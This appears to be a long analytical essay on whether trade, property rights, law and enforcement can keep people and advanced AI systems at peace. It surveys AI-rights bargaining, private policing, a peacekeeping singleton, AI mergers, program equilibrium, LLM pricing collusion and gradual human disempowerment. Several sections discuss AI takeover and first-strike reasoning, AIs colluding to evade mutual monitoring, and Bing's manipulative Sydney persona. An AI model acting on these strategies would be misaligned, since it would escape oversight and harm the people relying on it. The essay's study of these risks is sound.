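Trade, unlike an attack, benefits both sides. A contract not to attack would be useless, since the loser couldn't sue afterwards. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each will have gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack, so both do best by continuing to trade.

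The numbers depend on trade being fairly likely to continue. Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that trade will end, and say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges. But suppose each exchange has the same chance of being the last. The expected gain is then 3 divided by that chance, which is more than 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, that is about a 20% chance of trade ending each year. If an AI thought the chance was higher, no number of exchanges would be enough.

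An AI that expects people to attack has less to gain from trade and is more likely to attack first. The same is true of people who expect an attack from the AI, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein recognize that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when both sides would gain from trade, since neither wants to be the only one not attacking. They hope that legal rights for AIs would help both sides expect peace.

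The model also gives the winner of a war a fixed prize. But an AI that took over the world's factories could go on using them, so its prize would grow too. The right comparison is between a share of an economy that includes people and the whole of an economy that doesn't. Trade makes peace more attractive to the AI only to the extent that people add something it would lose by attacking them.

Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace parties. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Still, Britain and Germany traded heavily with each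 other until they went to war in the summer of 1914.

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights matter for AI systems of intermediate strength. A weak system poses little danger with or without rights, and one strong enough to win a conflict with humans easily, without damaging what it wants, would have no reason to keep its contracts. Rights could make things worse if an intermediate system used its earnings to become strong enough to win. So Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely, partly because secrecy about strength makes war more likely.

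They also suggest making conquest less rewarding. A system that automatically crippled the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover would do the AI great harm but leave people with most of what they need. In the condition at the start, this raises *d* for the AI much more than for people. It might also make an accident or a false alarm very damaging.

Property rights give an AI something to lose. An AI that owns nothing gains from any successful attack, but one that already holds a large share of resources through trade has to put that share at risk. This seems to be the best reason to consider AI rights as a safety measure, whether or not AI systems have any moral claim to them. However, enforcing both the rights and the duties requires courts and police that the strongest agents can't defeat.

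### Can enforcers compete?

Some libertarians think private companies could provide courts and police, which would make enforcement part of the voluntary order. If a burglar and his victim used different protection agencies, the agencies would usually prefer to take the case to an arbitrator they had chosen in advance, since fighting is expensive.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that such a market would turn into a state without anyone intending it. If two agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's customers switch because their agency can't protect them from the winner's customers. If each wins near its own headquarters, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to let a common court settle their disputes, which makes them parts of one system. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under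 one dominant agency. Nozick thought this agency could then rightly stop outsiders from using unreliable methods of justice against its customers, as long as it compensated the outsiders by protecting them too. The result is a minimal state, which does little except enforce rights.

An Independent Institute anthology includes Nozick's argument and several replies. In one, Roy Childs argued that the process Nozick described could run backwards. A new agency could copy the dominant agency's reliable methods and charge less, and the dominant agency would have no right to stop it. Childs may be correct about the agencies' rights, but that doesn't explain why an agency with most of the weapons would respect those rights.

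The economist Tyler Cowen (1992), in *Law as a Public Good*, reached a conclusion like Nozick's without relying on one agency's superior force. To settle disputes between their customers, protection agencies have to cooperate in a network, and the network must be able to punish outlaws, for example by refusing to recognize an agency that shelters thieves. But the network can use the same punishment against a competitor that charges less. It can therefore fix prices and keep out newcomers, and so effectively become a government.

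David Friedman, who had long defended private law, replied in 1994 that agencies could make agreements in pairs and wouldn't need one organization that could expel members. He also expected there to be too many agencies for them to collude easily. Cowen answered that the number of independent courts of last resort matters, rather than the number of agencies, and that today's many police forces don't compete with each other either. Private owners could also keep the profits from a takeover, which gives them more reason to attempt one.

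Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, defended Friedman's side by distinguishing self-enforcing cooperation from other kinds. Banks that share a payment card format want to keep using it because leaving would cut them off from customers. But if they agree to charge high fees, each has an incentive to undercut the others. Similarly, an agency might shun outlaws in its own interest and still refuse to help punish a competitor for low prices. Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agreed that outlaws would probably lose customers without much coordination, but still considered collusion a serious concern. He suggested allowing private law under antitrust rules, which somebody would have to enforce.

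Caplan and Stringham's distinction is a good answer to the claim that cooperation against criminals makes a cartel inevitable. It is less reassuring for AI enforcers. Human cartels break down partly because members cheat in secret, and AI agents that could inspect each other's code might be able to prevent that. There may also be far fewer independent enforcers than it appears. If ten thousand protection agencies all ran on models from three companies, an agreement among those companies might be enough to make all the agencies collude.

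Neither side in this debate has much evidence about modern societies, and their most important disagreement is about how large the strongest enforcer is compared with the rest. If it is small, the others can restrain it whether it is public or private; otherwise, it is already Nozick's dominant agency.

### A singleton that only keeps the peace

It may therefore be worth considering a singleton that does nothing except stop people and AI systems from attacking each other or preparing to take over. This would solve Fearon's commitment problems, because nobody would have to trust a rival's promise. Growing fast would no longer give others a reason to strike, and nobody would need to spend half their resources on weapons.

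The peacekeeper could also preserve much of what defenders of decentralization value, since many competing firms, courts and ways of life could exist under it. It wouldn't need to know what tin is worth or what people want for dinner, so Hayek's arguments against central planning mostly don't apply to it.

But the peacekeeper would have to spot an attack while it was being prepared. If a dangerous weapon could come from an ordinary laboratory or a rented data centre, the peacekeeper would have to watch laboratories and data centres everywhere. It would also have to decide what counts as an attack. Blowing up a factory clearly does, but it's less clear whether secretly training a much more capable AI or buying most of the world's chips does. Each decision would give the peacekeeper influence over matters that were supposed to be left to trade.

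A peacekeeper would have to stay stronger than everyone it policed, even if it enforced only minimal rules. In an economy where some agents double their output every few months, a fixed budget would soon leave it too weak, so it would have to grow as fast as they did or limit their growth.

Nobody could stop the strongest agent from breaking its own rules. If it had a 99% chance of winning a fight that destroyed 1% of everything, it could expect to end up with about 98% of the original total, so self-interest would restrain it only if it already owned nearly everything. Its good behaviour would have to come from its design, and its designers would have to build something very powerful that wants the right things, which is the problem voluntarists hoped to avoid.

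That problem would be easier for a peacekeeper than for a machine that ran the whole world, because preventing violence is a much narrower goal than giving everyone a good future. Designers could also build checks and balances into the singleton by dividing the power to act among several parts with different makers and requiring them to agree, as some countries do for nuclear launches. This would work only if the parts couldn't collude and no outside agent could corrupt enough of them to block or misuse the system.

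Defenders of voluntary cooperation would probably object that building such a peacekeeper would look like a takeover and provoke the first strike it was meant to prevent. That seems right if one country or company built it. The danger would be smaller if the main powers built it together and each could stop the project until it was finished. But they would have to agree on its rules while they still distrusted each other, and each would be giving up the means to enforce that agreement later.

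## Would advanced agents merge into one by agreement?

Rival powers would struggle to build a joint peacekeeper because each would have to give up its means of enforcing the deal. AI systems might find this easier. If they could inspect each other's programs, or build a successor that served all of them, they could agree to form a singleton. That would end the decentralized order without force or any breach of the rule of voluntary exchange.

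### Why merging might pay

The programmer Wei Dai raised this possibility in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge instead, they have to supervise managers and employees who have their own interests. Dai thought two AIs could avoid most of these problems by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and giving it everything they owned and knew. They would have to check it only once, while building it. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might merge into a singleton this way.

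In 2019 Dai made a similar argument about firms and states run by copies of one AI, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Because the copies would need little supervision, he saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why they shouldn't control everything. He thought some governments might put all their industries under one AI and outcompete countries that didn't.

Part of the gain would come from prices. Suppose one monopoly makes chips at a cost of $20 each, and another puts one chip in each robot it sells. At a price of *P* dollars, buyers want 100 − *P* robots. Each monopoly adds its own markup, so the chip sells for $60 and the robot for $80, and buyers take 20 robots. A merged firm would sell 40 robots at $60 each and make a profit of $1,600, compared with $1,200 for the two separate firms combined. So a merger between a supplier and its customer can benefit both firms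 and the buyers. But if two competing robot makers merged, the price would usually rise.

### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman took the idea of cooperating copies further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which is about emulations, or software copies of human brains. A superorganism is a group of emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. It could save one member at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. If it tested the saved version thoroughly for loyalty, every new copy would start out loyal, and deleting copies early would leave them little time to change.

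Shulman expected superorganisms to outbid other emulations for computing power, because competition would push wages so low that even a modest advantage would be decisive. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy a rival, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That prospect would deter most people, but it might not deter a superorganism, which could replace its lost copies using the hardware it captured.

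Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that values are more unified within a single organism than across a species, and within a team or firm than across a nation, which suggests that sharing values gets harder with scale. Emulations would adapt to their different jobs, and it might be impossible to combine their separate skills in one mind. A superorganism that allowed only brief copies of one version would have to give up much of this variety, and would innovate less. Hanson also thought property and contracts could provide most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

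Hanson's point about skills is weaker for AI models than for emulated brains, because engineers can train a new model on what many copies have done. His point about scale is stronger, since copies with the same values can still coordinate badly. But METR reported in August 2026 that many copies of one company's agents had cooperated without a market.

### Reading each other's code

Agents that don't share a goal need another reason to trust each other. Foresight Institute suggests people could use AI agents whose code both parties can read. Alice's agent would hand over her work if Bob delivered his by Friday, and Bob's agent would release his work within an hour of receiving hers. If the agents followed these rules literally, each would wait for the other and neither would deliver anything.

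*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how programs can escape this problem. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Both submit one that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise, so they cooperate with each other.

In Salib and Goldstein's model of conflict between people and an AI, each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each side submits a program to act for it. Tennenholtz's program keeps the peace if the other side has submitted the same program and attacks otherwise. If both sides submit it, they get peace. A side that switches to any other program is attacked and gets at most 1,000, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

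He also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. That minimum is 1,000 here, so the programs could also sustain an agreement in which one side attacks half the time and the other never does. The attacker would then average 4,000 and the other side 1,500. Readable code makes agreements enforceable, but the parties still have to bargain over which one to enforce.

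Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change the program's behaviour.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proof instead of matching. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they seem to be stuck like Alice's and Bob's agents. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

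Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of *P*, both would find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true. The formal system can prove this conditional from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate. This works even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

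Real computers can't search for proofs forever, but Critch's paper extended the result to programs with limited computing power. A program can instead simulate the other program, but two programs that both did this could go on simulating each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that occasionally cooperates without running a simulation, which ends the loop, and otherwise copies what the other program would do. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

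People can't take part in any of this directly. FairBot defects against anything whose cooperation it can't prove, which would include every human being. Cooperating unconditionally wouldn't help either, because PrudentBot, also designed by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. People could send programs to act for them, but those programs would have to be good enough to deal with the AIs' own programs.

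Language models can already read simple strategies written as code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with class names and comments removed, and 84% of the time with every name replaced by a random string. But these were short programs written by people. A language model's own behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they can read a short program, and a model that submits an honest program for one game can behave differently in the next.

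### Choosing the weights

Dai's merger avoids part of this difficulty because neither AI has to prove what it is already running. They could agree on how much weight the successor would give each one's goals, build it where both could watch, and hand over their resources in small matching steps, so that neither became much weaker than the other.

Hirshleifer's example of an arms race shows what they might gain. One party, A, had 60 units and the other, B, had 40. Each spent 25 on weapons and ended up with 25. A successor would need no weapons against either of them, so it could spend all 100 units on their goals. Suppose each party benefits equally from every doubling of the resources spent on its goal. If *w* is the weight on A's goal and *x* is the number of units spent on it, the successor maximizes

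*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(100 − *x*),

which it does by setting *x* = 100*w*.

| Weight on A's goal | Units for A's goal | Units for B's goal | Who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 | A |
| 0.4 | 40 | 60 | nobody |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | nobody |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | nobody |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | B |

Any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 leaves both better off than rivalry. But A can argue for 0.6, because it owned 60 units, while B can argue for 0.5, because rivalry leaves them equal. Each can also become more dangerous before the talks, since a party that would do better in a fight can demand more. So the prospect of a merger could start an arms race, even though the merger was supposed to end one.

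The division in the table depends on the assumption about doubling. If each party valued its hundredth unit as much as its first, the successor would spend everything on whichever goal had the larger weight. With equal weights, it would have no reason to prefer one division over another. The parties would then have to write a fixed division into the agreement.

### When the parties expect different things

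The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties share beliefs, any agreement that can't be improved for one without hurting another amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that this fails when the parties' beliefs differ.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy in advance, although neither cares about the colour. No fixed weighting of their utilities can produce that policy.

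The robot can produce it by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what happened. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, so giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20.

Over many events, this rule can leave one party with almost nothing. Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, and then ten events occur, each of which A had thought 60% likely and B 40%. A's weight is now about 58 times B's, so the successor spends less than 2 units on B's goal, although rivalry would have given B 25. B accepted these terms because it expected to win the bets. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could help negotiations if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, but after a full merger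 B would have no means of objecting.

AIs that shared their evidence might agree about most things, and then the weights would barely change. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but many small disagreements would be enough to change the weights significantly.

Critch studied the problem mainly to prevent an arms race. Two countries that can't agree on what a shared AI should do may each rush to build their own. Fairer terms for joint ownership would make that less likely. This is a strong argument for some kinds of merger, and Duettmann, Miller and Peterson should take it seriously, since they also fear an arms race.

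### What could keep agents apart

Checking the successor may be harder than Dai suggested. If it is a trained neural network, its builders can't simply read its goals from its code. If A is much cleverer than B, A could hide a preference for its own goal in the successor where B wouldn't find it. Each side would also have to make sure the other hadn't kept a secret copy of itself or some of its weapons.

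Shulman proposed inspection as a substitute for proof. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, and the teams' messages would be short and public to make hidden codes difficult. The inspectors would be regularly reset to a saved state so they couldn't pass on military secrets. Shulman thought adding more members could turn this arrangement into a singleton. It would be closer to a jointly owned peacekeeper than to Dai's merged mind, because the members would keep their own goals.

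Dai also considered groups of minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals to match. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had actually rewritten their goals. When only two groups were left, there might be nobody to do this, so the process could stop there. A world of two giant agents would not be a singleton, but it would be far from one where every participant is small compared with the rest.

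Some goals also can't be averaged. An AI is corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change it. Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that wasn't, because their successor would either accept a shutdown or not. If merging is a big advantage, the AIs that people can still control will be at a disadvantage.

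Hanson had hoped that powerful AIs would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law would protect people. Dai concluded that AIs that could merge wouldn't need law for that purpose, so people couldn't rely on them to preserve it.

### Acting together without merging

Agents can get some of the benefits of a merger just by not competing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices for competing sellers. The models charged more than competition would normally allow, although nobody had told them to collude. They did so partly because they expected rivals to retaliate against price cuts. When the researchers planted worries about a price war in a model's reasoning, it charged significantly more. Small changes in the instructions also made a large difference.

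Such collusion can be unstable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with ordinary instructions kept prices high on average, but their prices were erratic. Automatically improved instructions made the prices steadier, and this effect held in new market settings.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) is more encouraging. Pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high, but differences between agents weakened the collusion. A difference in model size alone had little effect. A simple instruction not to collude lowered prices to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to cost. This is good evidence that sellers can prevent collusion if they want to, but sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to do so. Differences between agents would also offer less protection if most sellers used the same few models.

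Collusion would be more dangerous among AIs that are supposed to watch each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation stands for collusion between two AIs that should be reporting each other. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more they cooperated. So openness that helps AIs keep their promises could also help them conspire against the people relying on them. Designers may want to let people inspect these AIs while limiting what the AIs know about one another.

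Defenders of voluntary exchange would probably need something like antitrust law, which would forbid some deals that everyone directly involved wants. They can justify this by their own standard, because a merger that creates an agent larger than the rest of the world harms people who never agreed to it. Enforcing the law would be harder. A court can block a merger or cancel a written contract, but pricing agents can coordinate without a contract if they expect each other to retaliate, and so could AIs able to prove how each other would behave.

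## Would the order still serve people whose work it no longer needs?

Even if antitrust law kept AI systems separate and courts kept them peaceful, people would still need something to sell to the AIs. In their chapter for Foresight Institute, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson accept that AIs may eventually outcompete people at everything, but they expect trade to continue because people would keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of work.

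### A cook and a machine

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals, and a person can make 1 design or 5 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. Both sides gain if they trade at 5 designs a meal. The person can cook for an hour and trade her 5 meals for 25 designs, although she could have made only one herself. The machine's owner gets 5 meals for 25 designs, instead of giving up 50 designs to have the machine cook them.

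The owner gains because machine time is scarce. Suppose anyone can rent another copy of the machine for $2 an hour. A copy can cook 100 meals in that hour, so a meal costs 2 cents (ignoring ingredients), and nobody will pay the person more than that. She earns 10 cents an hour. Cooking is still her best choice, because designs now sell for a fifth of a cent each, and an hour of cooking buys 50 of them. So she gains more from trade than before, but the owner no longer gains anything by dealing with her, because a meal costs 2 cents whoever cooks it.

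Whether she can live on this wage depends on what she has to buy. An hour's work still pays for 5 meals, so she may not go hungry. But making more copies of the machines doesn't create more land, and if a room costs $10 a day, she would have to work 100 hours a day to rent it. Comparative advantage guarantees that she can gain something by trading, but the gain may be too small to live on.

### Wages and labour's share

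In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result for a whole economy. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. Wages then approach the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. An hour of the cook's work saves 3 minutes of machine time, so her hourly wage is the rent on those 3 minutes. If demand for other uses raised the machine's rent to $400 an hour, she would earn $20. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading the model as a formal version of the hope that a superhuman AI would still trade with people because its own time has other uses.

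Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, but it can grow with a fixed amount of supplementary work. He proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, so people can't keep some of it to themselves by specializing, as they might in the textbook account of trade. If only people cooked while machines made more and more designs, meals would become so expensive that owners would switch some machines to cooking. The cost of cooking by machine would then set the price of a meal. People might keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their pay couldn't rise above the cost of automating it.

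The share of income that goes to workers therefore shrinks as computing power grows. If *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human work and *Q* is the computing power the economy has, labour's share is at most

*H*/(*Q* + *H*).

Suppose replacing one person takes 10^16 operations a second, near the low end of the range Restrepo gives for a human brain. For 8 billion people, *H* is then 8 × 10^25 operations a second.

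| Operations per second the economy has | Most that labour's share can be |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | 44% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% |

Restrepo puts today's total at about 10^21 and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54. Wages stay about the same down the table while everything else grows. The economy as a whole does very well, especially if AI also does science. For example, if computing power grows 20% a year, and ideas get harder to find at a rate that makes technology improve half as fast as computing power grows, output grows 30% a year.

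Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before. They would produce as much as they used to. If employers outside were paying them less than that, moving them would raise total output, but competitive markets should already have made output as large as possible. So their wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones. The proof covers only total wages, so translators could lose a great deal if plumbers gained more.

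It also assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce, and Restrepo acknowledges that the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for any other scarce resource. A tenant farmer who grows $30,000 of food a year and pays $10,000 in rent will lose her field if a company offers the landlord $40,000 a year to use it to power computers. If she owns the field, she can take the $40,000 and be better off. Restrepo replies that people also own the land, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise. That doesn't help people who own no land.

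Competition for land could be fierce. About 1,000 square metres of good farmland can feed one person on a mostly vegetable diet. The same field, half covered with solar panels, would produce roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run more than a dozen of today's AI chips day and night.

The zone would also work only if people kept their old skills. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a catastrophic case in which they don't. People who expect machines to outdo them learn less and have fewer successful role models, so it becomes efficient to replace them even where they once had a comparative advantage. He calls this a tail risk, and its likelihood is hard to estimate. But the possibility is a fair objection to any argument that assumes human skills stay fixed while machines improve.

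Wages may give little warning before they fall, so a boom in wages would be weak evidence that workers were safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) illustrates this with a simple model, inspired by the work of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise and then collapse before machines can do everything. Wages rise while a few essential tasks still need people, because automation elsewhere makes those tasks more valuable. They collapse when too many workers compete for too few tasks. Restrepo also expects the wages of people with a particular skill to drop suddenly if a new algorithm automates their last task when computing power is plentiful, though his proof puts a floor under total wages.

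### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) thinks we don't because we can't tell ants what to do or promise them anything, even though their work would be useful to us. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so one could probably hire it for $5 a day in sugar. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, the colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day, and a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, where people can't reach. Nobody can get this work by stealing from ants.

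People can't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, but AI systems and people can communicate. Grace adds that simple trades need few shared concepts. If people could tell ants nothing more than to leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would benefit. An AI much cleverer than people could likewise hire someone without explaining its plans.

Ants can do many things that people can't. Grace concedes that people may at some point have less to offer AI than ants could offer us, but she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while.

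Trade would probably stop when transaction costs exceeded the value of a person's work. An hour of the cook's work is worth 3 minutes of machine time. If a buyer's AI needs 4 minutes of each hour to instruct her and check the food, hiring her is a net loss even if she works for nothing. For trade to continue, AIs must be able to communicate with people, and do so quickly. Since AIs would probably find it easier to deal with each other, people could lose their customers before their work became worthless.

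People could still offer to get out of the way. Grace points out that this is worth something even from a creature without skills. But if it would cost an AI company $100 to remove a woman from a house, it has no reason to pay her more than $100 to leave, however much the house is worth to her. Unless the law protects her, the payment would depend on how much trouble she could cause, like the settlements Fearon thought rational states would make to avoid a war.

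### How institutions could stop depending on people

Low wages would matter less if governments and other institutions kept looking after people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because none of them can function without people. People influence these systems visibly by voting and shopping, and less visibly by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

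Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and their customers can pay for it because they earn wages too. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. A company that replaces a purchasing manager with a cheaper and faster AI gains an advantage, so its rivals have to follow. It also avoids payroll taxes and workplace rules, which don't apply to software. Students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so employers come to depend more on machines. Each decision is voluntary and makes sense to the person making it, but together they move income away from workers.

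Suppose people's income starts at 95 and grows 3% a year, while AI-run companies' spending on their own expansion starts at 5 and grows 30% a year.

| Year | People's income | AI companies' spending | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 128 | 69 | 65% |
| 20 | 172 | 950 | 15% |
| 30 | 231 | 13,100 | 2% |

People's income more than doubles, but they lose nearly all their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if the companies bid up the price of things people can't do without. In the table, the economy grows about 133-fold. If land prices rose as much, a household that now spends a tenth of its income on land would need more than five times its new income to keep the same plot. AI might prevent some of this by making land and energy more productive.

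States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. States also rely on police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing would risk less by ignoring its citizens. It could still hold elections while AI systems drafted laws too complicated for voters or politicians to follow.

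The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for generous public services. Those two countries are better evidence that a government can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say in how they are governed. Norway also has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. Its history fits the paper's main recommendation, which is to pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens.

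Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to survive. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so an idea might spread among them whatever it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online, developers trained later models on text that included them, and even other companies' models can now slip into the role after a few lines of prompting. People may also come to rely on AI companions because these are more patient than their friends.

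A healthy institution might correct the others. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this only moves the problem to the state, because citizens who once funded it would now depend on it. AI companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax.

Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments spend more on them than on any other group, largely because they vote. So people can keep political influence after employers stop needing them. But workers also have reasons to support pensioners, since many have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. No country has shown that votes are enough to protect people when hardly anyone works.

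The argument also depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. If progress stalled while important jobs still needed people, most of the order's dependence on their work would remain.

### Owning the machines

The most obvious reply is that people don't need wages if they own the machines. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a human economy and an AI economy that grow side by side, each accumulating its own physical capital. Inequality within the human economy might be fairly low. This works as long as the AIs respect people's property.

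Ownership is a good answer to the wage problem, at least for people who own something. But a payment from the government is less secure than an asset. In 2016 the governor of Alaska cut residents' yearly payment from the state's oil fund by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Carvalho expects elites to have no incentive to support a universal income once they don't need other people's work. Countries that taxed AI heavily might also fall behind those that didn't.

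Direct ownership preserves people's income better than it preserves their influence. Suppose a family and an AI-run fund each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. The family spends 5% of its wealth every year, and the fund reinvests everything. After 30 years the family has $66 million and the fund has $237 million. The family is very rich, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about a fifth. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the advantages when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich, so the example is weak evidence that owners would end up poor.

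Owners might also keep AI systems working for people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses giving AI agents a corporate form, in companies that people own. An owner has little reason to let an AI spend the company's money on the AI's own aims. The paper also points out that the returns from automation will have to go somewhere. This is a good argument for clear ownership, but owners can only object to spending they notice, and they may see little more than the dividend if the company makes millions of decisions a day.

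All of this requires someone to enforce property rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve those rights. If AIs did most of the policing, human owners would rely on a police force that no longer needed them, even if it never broke the law.

### An agent for everyone

People could also use AI to defend their interests. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. Its author, Seb Krier, works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. If a child on a street has asthma, the agents of the families there could charge diesel lorries a fee to enter, and a lorry's agent could pay or take another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition within moments and name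 a single price.

This would solve much of the problem of the fisher and the dye works, in which bargaining costs too much when many people each lose a little. Obadia (2026) presents a similar vision for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in which agents act as people's "faithful representatives". Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among their possible remedies, since delegates could keep up with decisions that move too fast for people to take part in.

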